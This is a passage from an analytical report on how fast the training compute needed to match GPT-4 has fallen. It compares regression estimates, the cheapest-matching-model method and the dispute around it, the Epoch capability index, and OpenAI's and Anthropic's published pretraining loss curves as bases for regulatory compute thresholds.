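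GPT-4, for example, is at 1.60, which is on the upper edge of the band with a rate of 300× and inside the band with a rate of 10×. Moving the band by 0.1, about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, changes the estimated rate thirtyfold. The bands starting at 1.5 and 1.6 would also contain GPT-4, but there are no results for them, probably because too few models qualified.

The rate of 300× a year cannot last. Over 45 months, it would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4 to about 10^16 FLOP, a small fraction of what AlexNet used in 2012. Such high rates can arise when two models come out close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. A rate of 10× a year would reduce the compute needed to match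 GPT-4 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP over the same 45 months, only two to four times what OpenAI used for GPT-2. That is more plausible, but still hard to believe for a developer starting from raw text.

The paper also measures how much capability rose among models with about the same compute. The median rise was 0.4 units a year. Among models close to GPT-4's compute, it was 0.3 to 0.4, equivalent to a 6× to 11× fall in required compute a year if k is 0.168. These estimates are more stable than the results for the capability bands near GPT-4, but converting them to compute brings back the uncertainty about k.

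### Taking distilled models out and putting them back

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the main estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, which doesn't include the compute used for the teacher model.

They then repeated the analysis with the distilled models included. This added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and lowered the average k slightly, to 0.1625. The rate hardly changed, at about 5× a year, even though distilled models reach their scores with unusually little compute and might have been expected to raise it clearly.

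This analysis could miss even a large effect from distillation, because the yearly rise in b now had an interval from 0.0 to 0.5, which allows for anything from no progress to about 22× a year. The sorting was also unreliable, because AI companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. The researchers think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of the leading models in their data, from GPT-4.5. Many recent models were probably also trained on synthetic data, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. Both versions of the analysis therefore probably include models that had help from other models.

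Distilled models are also unlikely to affect a rate that depends on record-setting models. Ho points out in his essay that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not produce models more capable than the teacher model.

A more basic problem is that comparing how fast compute requirements fall with and without distillation would miss any saving that stays constant over time. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed for a given capability thirtyfold, roughly as it did for DistilBERT, and that this factor stays the same every year. A developer with a teacher model would always need a thirtieth of the compute of a developer without one, but both requirements would fall at the same yearly rate.

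### The index in 2026

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. Epoch AI refits all the models together whenever new results come in, which can change a model's score even if nobody has tested it again. The index now covers 240 models, and the highest score is 173.

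GPT-4's score has barely changed between versions of the index. It was 125.80 in a version whose newest models date from December 2025, and 126.19 in a later one that includes models from August 2026. The uncertainty has roughly halved, but the 90% interval still runs from 120.78 to 130.06. This interval is almost 0.4 units wide on the paper's scale, four times the shift that separates a rate of 300× from one of 10×. With k at 0.168, that width means a tenfold range in the compute needed to match GPT-4, before any assumption about the pace of progress.

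In the later version, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. Six points is 0.25 units. If the compute of non-reasoning models grew 4.5-fold a year, that growth alone would add k × log 4.5, which is also 0.25 units, so none of their gain would come from better methods. The same calculation for reasoning models gives an efficiency gain of about 7× a year. These figures are rough, because compute probably did not grow at the same pace in both groups, but they suggest that reasoning accounts for much of the measured gain at the frontier.

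This matters because F mostly leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use at run time and in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that both kinds of compute grew at around the time these models appeared, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore uncounted compute. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index now takes each model's best result across all its settings. If so, this would favor models with a compute-intensive reasoning mode.

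Epoch AI has also introduced separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better at software than their general scores predict. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, at 166, but Claude Fable 5.1 led it in software engineering by 167 to 164. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might therefore get a different compute figure from the cybersecurity index than from the general one, although nobody seems to have calculated it.

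Epoch AI also doesn't seem to have repeated the 6× estimate with the newer data. Its list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, runs to September 2026 and contains no replacement. Ho's best guess of 10×, from February, is a judgment based on several studies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also uses the index, but with a higher slope, drawn from Epoch AI's work, of 6.5 index points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). On the earlier paper's scale, that is a k of 0.27, well above the 0.168 from the Llama families. By the shortcut above, the compute needed would then fall by less than 2× a year. The higher slope may have the same upward bias as the fit to all models, but the difference shows that k remains unsettled a year after the earlier paper came out.

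The disagreement also matters beyond compute thresholds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of compute. They do in 49% of the simulations. This share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and finds that this rate contributes more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

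## GPT-4's benchmark score: finding the cheapest later model that matches it

The simplest way to measure what it takes to match GPT-4 is to find the later model that reached its benchmark score with the least compute. Scher did this in December 2025 for scores at intervals of five points. Across these scores, the compute needed fell by an average of 16× or 60× a year, depending on the type of average. At GPT-4's score, it fell by 8.6× a year, and by July 2025 it was around 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI had used. The faster rates cannot have continued to the present, because they would make GPT-4 easier to match than GPT-2.

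### The method

Scher took the scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The version he used, 3.0, averages ten tests. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) lists the tests, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, following instructions, reading long documents and using software tools. GPT-4 scored 21.5, and GPT-5, the top model in autumn 2025, scored 68.

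The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 20.
2. List all the models that score at least that much, with their release dates and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.
3. Go through the list by date and keep each model that used less compute than every model before it.
4. Plot the compute of the remaining models against their dates, on a scale that goes up by factors of ten, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

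Ho and colleagues' check on single bands of capability works almost the same way as Scher's method. But their bands have an upper limit, which excludes a model that is much better than the reference even if it used less compute. Scher includes such models, which makes more sense if the question is how little compute is enough. He also keeps distilled models, so his results describe the compute needed for assisted reproduction.

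### Results by score level

The table gives results for models whose compute estimates Epoch AI considers at least likely to be right. The last column shows how much the rate changes when Scher leaves out one record-setting model at a time.

| Score at least | New minimums | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
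| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

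Above 45, each level has at most two new minimums, a few weeks apart. The rates at those levels range from 2× to 11×, and Scher leaves them out of his average.

He gives the other levels weights from 5 to 9, which he calls subjective. The weighted average of the slopes is 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. The median of all the slopes, including those he gives no weight, is 16× a year. His overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

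The 60× figure depends heavily on two levels. With the same weights, it falls to 25× without the level at 45, and to 17× without both that level and the one at 25. The median is therefore the better summary of this table.

The yearly rate at 45 is so high partly because it extrapolates from a short period. The fitted line there falls about 330-fold in less than seven months, while the line at 20 falls about 150-fold in 28 months. The total reductions are similar, but the yearly rate at 45 is 3,500 times the rate at 20.

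### The models on GPT-4's line

The line that matters for GPT-4 is the one at 20. (GPT-4 is also the first model on the lines at 5, 10 and 15. At 5, that is because the data lack weaker models from before 2023, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate. At 10 and 15, Scher thinks GPT-4 may really have been the first.)

GPT-4 starts the line at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Seven further models set new minimums, the last of them on 15 July 2025. This was almost certainly EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, from the South Korean company LG. The lines at 15, 20 and 25 all end on that day, and EXAONE is known to be an important point on the one at 25. A fall of 8.6× a year from GPT-4's starting point would put the minimum in July 2025 at

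2.1 × 10^25 / 8.6^2.33 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

A model with 1.2 billion parameters would use that much compute if it trained on about 19 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion, so the figure is plausible, although a fitted line may not pass exactly through its last point.

Llama 3.1-405B outscored GPT-4 in July 2024, but it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it did not lower the minimum compute needed to match GPT-4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, came out three weeks after EXAONE. It also scores above 40 on this index, well ahead of GPT-4.

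The least compute that any released model has used to match GPT-4's score is also only an upper bound on what is needed. Developers make models small so that they are cheap to run, and compensate by training them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. According to DeepMind's formula, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 440 billion tokens would reach the same pretraining loss as one with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 19 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth as much. The formula doesn't cover later training, but it suggests that a developer who cared only about training compute could use well under 10^23 FLOP.

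### The dispute over Llama and Grok

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised two objections in the comments on Scher's post. The first concerned Llama 3.1-405B, which starts the line at 25, and xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP), which starts the line at 45. Shah said people widely believe that the developers of both models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could then match those models with far less compute without having made much progress. He expected that without these two models, Scher's results would look like those of earlier studies. He also suggested giving separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

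Scher ran the analysis again without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Even without Grok 3, compute on the line at 45 falls by more than 3,000× a year. The lines at 30, 35 and 40 never included either model, and compute on them falls by 16× to 26×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong to think the two models drove the results. But he thought it significant that removing what was in effect one data point, Grok 3, had lowered the average so much, and he preferred the median for that reason.

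Scher also acknowledged that missing data makes some lines too steep. OpenAI's o1 is left out because there is no good estimate of its compute, but it would have reached Grok 3's level earlier, and plausibly with less compute.

Shah's second objection was that the results vary too much for the method to be reliable. The rates run from 1.2× to 19,000× if Scher uses only the most certain compute estimates, and the method cannot produce a rate below 1× because each new minimum is lower than the last. If he also includes the least certain estimates, Grok 4 is added to the data and one level gives a rate of 2.65 × 10^16. Ho and colleagues had put their own version of this analysis in an appendix for a similar reason. Scher was unconvinced, because their main estimate relies on just twelve Llama models to determine the effect of compute. Shah replied that the problem was the spread of the results,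 which more models do not remove.

Scher answered that the spread should make people doubt any particular number, but that most of the results are well above the 3× he used to believe. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, so their views ended up fairly close.

The first objection mostly doesn't apply to GPT-4's line, because the line starts with an OpenAI model and neither Llama 3.1-405B nor Grok 3 sets a minimum on it. The rate is still sensitive to the starting point. If Scher uses only the most certain compute estimates, GPT-4 is excluded, the line at 20 begins in July 2024, and the rate rises from 8.6× to 40×.

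### Errors that make small models look too good

Searching for the model with the lowest compute tends to select underestimates. If Epoch AI's compute estimate for a model is much too low, that model is likely to set a new minimum, whereas an estimate that is much too high usually has no effect. In an early version of Scher's analysis, mistaken estimates for just two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, raised the overall rate to about 200×. Scher corrected the errors he found.

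Random errors have the same effect even if nobody makes a mistake. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, and in its own tests those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If ten models had all used the same compute and their estimates had random errors of that size, we would expect the lowest estimate to be four to five times too low. These estimates are also circular here, because they assume a relation between score and compute that the analysis is meant to measure. The problem is smaller for models like EXAONE, whose size is public.

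The scores also favor later models. Developers can train a model specifically for the kinds of questions on well-known tests, and the questions can leak into the training text. Both problems get worse with time. GPT-4's developers could not have prepared for most of the index, because tests such as the 2025 edition of the AIME, a mathematics contest, did not exist yet. Scher also concedes that almost nobody was training models to use tools in 2023. A later model can therefore match GPT-4 on this index by being good at tasks OpenAI wasn't aiming for.

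It may also fall short of GPT-4 in ways the index hardly measures. The year-end edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* reports that among models with downloadable weights, those with more parameters reliably answer more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, the company's test of factual knowledge. Version 3.0 of the index did not include that test. A model with 1.2 billion parameters may match GPT-4's average score on reasoning, mathematics and code while answering far fewer factual questions correctly.

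Scher also notes that Artificial Analysis labels some scores of older models as estimates but doesn't explain how it made them. When he restricted the data to models released from July 2024 on, most of which the company had tested itself, the median was still about 17×.

### Longer answers instead of more training

Scher uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4 answered directly, so extra compute at run time offsets part of the saving in training compute. On version 3.0 of the index, Artificial Analysis found that reasoning models generated about 77 million tokens on average, against 14 million for other models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 with reasoning and 41 without, a difference of almost two of Scher's levels.

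Shah counted this as a reason Scher's rates are too high. Scher compared it to the adoption of transformers, which he would count as algorithmic progress. But he accepted that the comparison might be unfair if reasoning only moves compute from training to use.

His own test case, the two Alibaba models described earlier, suggests that it is not a simple exchange. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens on the index and the older Qwen2.5-72B only 8.5 million. But the newer model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token instead of 72 billion. At two operations per parameter, writing the answers took

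2 × 72 billion × 8.5 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B

2 × 3 billion × 60 million ≈ 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B

The newer model therefore needed fewer operations to run as well as to train, despite its higher price. Its training took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh of the older model's. Over seven and a half months, that implies that training compute fell by a factor of about 46 a year. But Scher chose both models because they were unusually efficient for their time, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was distilled from larger models.

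The compute saved by adding reasoning is also a one-time gain. A model that matched GPT-4 in 2025 could use less compute because it reasoned and GPT-4 did not. A 2025 reasoning model already has this advantage, so developers trying to match it have to save compute another way.

### What falling prices suggest

The price of using a model of fixed ability is a rough check on these rates, because smaller models are cheaper to train and to run. In Scher's data, the lowest price per token for a score of at least 20 fell by a factor of 20 per year. This overstates users' savings, because newer models generate more tokens.

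In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes the extra tokens into account. For a given score, this cost fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To estimate how much of the fall came from better methods, they looked only at models with downloadable weights, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year. Their results on a test of graduate-level science ranged from 1.7× a year for the weakest models to 31× for the strongest.

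Artificial Analysis reported in autumn 2025 that GPT-4-level intelligence had become 100 times cheaper, or about 6× a year. It attributes a factor of about ten to smaller models and designs that use fewer of their parameters at a time, about three to better software for running them, and about three to better chips. It describes these figures as "highly indicative". Only the factor of ten, or 2.5× a year, would much affect training compute, and developers offset part of that reduction by training small models on more text.

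Prices therefore suggest a lower rate than Scher's averages, and he treats them as a small reason to revise his estimate down. Prices also don't measure independent progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the 3× figure for running costs but thinks most of it comes from distilling each new leading model into a "mini" version.

### GPT-4's level in December 2026

The table starts from 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and applies each rate for 45 months.

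| Yearly fall | Total reduction | Compute to match GPT-4 | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 62× | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Training gpt-oss-20b |
| 8.6× | 3,200× | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Three to seven times the original GPT-2 |
| 10× | 5,600× | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | Two to four times the original GPT-2 |
| 16× | 33,000× | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | Less than the original GPT-2 |
| 60× | 4.7 million× | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | An eighth of the $73 run that matched GPT-2 |

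The last row is not credible. Its compute figure is about half of what Karpathy's llm.c run used for the smallest GPT-2. If the compute needed fell 60× a year, reproducing GPT-4 would have taken less compute than reproducing GPT-2 by June 2026.

In Scher's data, one fast decline has already stopped. The lowest compute for a score of at least 10 fell by 70× a year until April 2024. No later model in the data lowered it further, although the data continue until at least September 2025. At the earlier rate, it would have fallen by another factor of more than 400 in that time. Developers may have reached a limit or simply had no reason to train even smaller models for such a low score. Either way, a rate that holds for a year or two after a model's release is a poor guide to what happens later.

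The first row, however, underestimates how quickly the required compute falls for developers who can learn from existing models. Gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-4's score with 3 × 10^23 FLOP in August 2025, more than a year earlier than the 3× rate implies.

The best-known small model from 2026 doesn't test the rows in between. Willison (2026) reports that in August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on a newer, harder version of the index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If Alibaba used all 27 billion parameters for each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5, pretraining took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 700 times the figure in the 10× row, for a model far better than GPT-4. To confirm the 10× row, someone would have to reach GPT-4's score with, say, a billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens, and there seems to be no public example.

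Judging from released models, then, assisted reproduction of GPT-4's score takes at most about 10^23 FLOP. It could take a tenth of that if a developer tried to minimize training compute. A threshold that covers every model that does as well as GPT-4 on these ten tests would have to be at least a hundred times lower than the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. Shah declined because settling a bet takes time, but he gave his own forecast. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025. They gave it a score of 65.9 and, following Epoch AI, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Both men forecast the least training compute that any model scoring at least 65 would have used one year later.

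| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13× |

Shah added that he expected this measure to exaggerate what he would call catch-up progress. Nobody seems to have scored either forecast since the deadline passed, and the index has changed so much that it is no longer clear how to score them.

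According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 3.0 ended in December 2025, the month of the forecasts. By the deadline the company was using version 4.3, which kept only three of the ten original tests. Version 5.0 dropped those three in October. The scale also changed with version 4.0, when the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the news site The Decoder. To score 65 on the September 2026 index, a model would have had to be much better than the one the forecasters had in mind.

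One could instead look for the most economical model that matches or beats DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* lists the model's score as 32.9, and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists it as 25.4, presumably because the scores come from different versions. But the newer versions test factual knowledge and long office tasks, which may be harder for small models, so this would be a different question from the one Scher and Shah answered.

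Even the starting score of 65.9 is doubtful. LLMBase also lists V3.2-Exp's results on the ten tests of version 3.0, and they average 57. DeepSeek's final V3.2, a later model, scored 66, so the forecasts may have combined its score with the name and date of V3.2-Exp. If so, reaching 65 was harder than matching V3.2-Exp.

Qwen 3.8 27B is clearly good enough on any of these readings, but its training compute, probably 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is above both forecast intervals. The forecasts could still be right, because a much smaller model might also have been good enough. A model trained on 18 trillion tokens of text would have about 1.8 billion active parameters at Scher's central compute figure and about 2.8 billion at Shah's. Running the ten original tests on models of those sizes released before the deadline could settle the question. A regulator tracking GPT-4's level this way would need to repeat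 the exercise every year, using a fixed set of tests and some questions that developers have never seen.

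## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves: using the developers' own measurements

For models as large as GPT-4, most estimates have come from outsiders who had to guess how much compute a company used, which the company itself knows. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its base models, including GPT-4. (Base models have been pretrained but not fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning.) Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later. Neither company has released the training compute behind each loss, which would let a regulator look up how much compute is now needed to match GPT-4's loss. Even with those figures, a loss target would leave out most of what has made models better since 2023.

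### Thirteen models and one body of code

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a common yardstick. He calls it log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) presents the idea as an answer to how the pace of AI development could be measured, a question left open in September when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

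Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's loss is the average over all tokens in the test text. OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training.

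The table gives the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or stage | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
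| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

These losses are far below the 3.28 of the GPT-2 speedrun, but the two tests use different text, and code is much easier to predict than web pages.

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

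### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts this speedup at a factor of roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

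The slower line describes the early years only roughly. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take 3.6 years at the line's rate of 0.022 a year, so the loss must have been nearly flat for most of the time after GPT-4.

One explanation for the break is mundane. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then trained larger models with compute it already had. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation as the null hypothesis.

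That account includes both better methods and larger training runs, but only better methods reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4. A graph of loss against release date can't separate the two, and Raschka says he would love to see the same graph with training compute on the x-axis.

The years when the loss stayed flat are just as hard to interpret without knowing how much compute each model took. If GPT-5.2's base model had taken a tenth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI's graph would look the same. The compute needed to match GPT-4's loss may therefore have fallen a lot in those years.

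### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test text and units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

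Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is less keen on basing a limit on it, mainly because large-scale reinforcement learning has made models much more capable with almost no change in loss. He also worries that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Lorica (2026) highlights these last two worries in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

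A regulator who only wants to measure the compute behind a given loss can ignore what developers would do under a limit. The missing reinforcement learning still matters, as the comparison of loss with benchmark scores below shows.

The only compute figure in either company's disclosure is Kaplan's upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most Claude models of 2026. It doesn't help with GPT-4 because it is nearly five times the compute GPT-4 used.

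### How a regulator could read off the answer

With the developers' cooperation, the procedure would be fairly simple:

1. OpenAI runs GPT-4's base model on a fixed test text. The result is the target, which is 0.91 on the text OpenAI already uses.
2. Each developer reports the training compute and the loss of its later base models. The least compute among those that reach the target is an upper bound on what is needed.
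3. Each developer also trains a few small models with its current methods and reports their losses on the same text.
4. The regulator draws a curve through the small models and finds the compute at which it crosses the target.

The small models are necessary because the leading companies no longer aim for a loss as high as GPT-4's, so their big models will tend to use more compute than the target requires. Even a model with a loss of exactly 0.91 might have used more compute than necessary. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, suspects from the curves that both companies keep pretraining their existing models on more text, which would mean the resulting models used more than the minimum compute needed to reach their loss.

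Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^23 FLOP and gets a loss of 0.95, and another with 10^24 FLOP and gets 0.87. (OpenAI and Anthropic have published no such figures, so these are imaginary.) The target of 0.91 is halfway between the two losses. On a scale that goes up by factors of ten, halfway between the two amounts of compute is

10^23.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

One of the difficulties Pachocki lists with loss is that its floor, the lowest value it can reach, is unknown. The floor hardly matters here, because the small models are on both sides of the target. If the curve flattens toward a floor of 0.5, the estimate changes only from 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.0 × 10^23.

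Errors in the loss matter more. Here, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.08, so an error of 0.01 changes the compute estimate by about a third.

The developers' own loss curves would be better evidence than a fit to published results like Ho and colleagues'. The methods stay the same within each set of runs, which answers Whitfill's objection that better developers may also use more data or compute. The curves would also cover today's methods close to the scale that matters, whereas Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. Developers need small runs like these anyway to plan their large ones, so the extra expense should be modest.

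### Which of the numbers are public

| What the regulator needs | What the companies have published |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | About 0.91, on OpenAI's own code |
| Losses of later OpenAI base models | Yes, on the same code |
| Losses of Claude base models | Yes, on different text and in different units |
| GPT-4's loss on a text that several developers use | No |
| Training compute of each OpenAI model | No |
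| Training compute of each Claude model | Only that most models of 2026 were below 10^26 FLOP |
| Small runs with current methods | No |

So outsiders know the target but can't work out how much compute is needed to reach it. Their estimates of individual models' training compute can be far off. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's disclosure, he thinks several of them probably used less than 10^26.

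Nesov also tried the calculation for a much newer reference model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0. If training it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that have become available since then reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would now need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both inputs are guesses, but Anthropic presumably knows the actual values.

### Equal loss and very different ability

Even with every number in the table, the regulator would have measured only the compute needed to match GPT-4's base model. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

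If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a loss target would miss a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the slope Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, a developer would need about 230 times as much training compute to gain 22 points with unchanged methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a higher slope, which still implies about 30 times as much.

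A compute threshold based on matching GPT-4's loss would be too high. GPT-4 had no reasoning training, and later base models with about the same loss became far more capable after such training. A developer using today's post-training could therefore match GPT-4's benchmark scores from a weaker base model, with a loss above 0.91, and the threshold would miss that model. The extra training and longer answers would use some of the compute saved, but the extra training also counts as training compute, so the regulator could add it in.

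In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the effect across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released from January 2025 to July 2026. He computed the loss of each model's base model, then predicted the model's score on the capabilities index from that loss and the model's release date. For a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the improvement happened without any fall in loss.

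By the same two slopes, 6.9 points a year corresponds to a yearly increase in training compute of about 3 to 5.5 times. This rough conversion suggests that a loss target misses yearly gains about as large as those in many estimates of the whole trend. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Some of the models he studied may also have improved by training on the outputs of stronger ones, which would make his figure too high for a developer working alone.

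In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use a long answer as well as in prediction, and both indexes let them write as much as they need. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of long answers before 2026 and mainly in prediction afterwards.

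Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They would still support a limit on loss, because an incomplete limit can be extended later.

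To measure reproduction more directly, the regulator could ask developers to post-train their small models as usual and report benchmark scores as well as losses. It would then have two curves, one for the compute needed to match GPT-4's loss and one for the compute needed to match its capabilities.

### Tokens and test texts

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company's graph may not correct for this.

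Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens. At a loss of 0.91 per token, the total is 910. If a newer tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of

910 / 950 ≈ 0.958

The newer model's loss is 0.048 higher, although the model is just as good. At METR's early rate, OpenAI needed more than two years to lower its loss by that much. In the imaginary scaling runs above, a difference of 0.048 would change the compute estimate by a factor of four. The solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, or to make some equivalent correction, as Ivanov did. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its base models may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the graph suggests.

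The choice of text could matter too. Newer models train on more code, so they may have improved more on OpenAI's codebase than on language in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but says OpenAI admits that the test text is small. But when Ivanov tested open models, the choice of text made little difference to his main result. He tried web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data.

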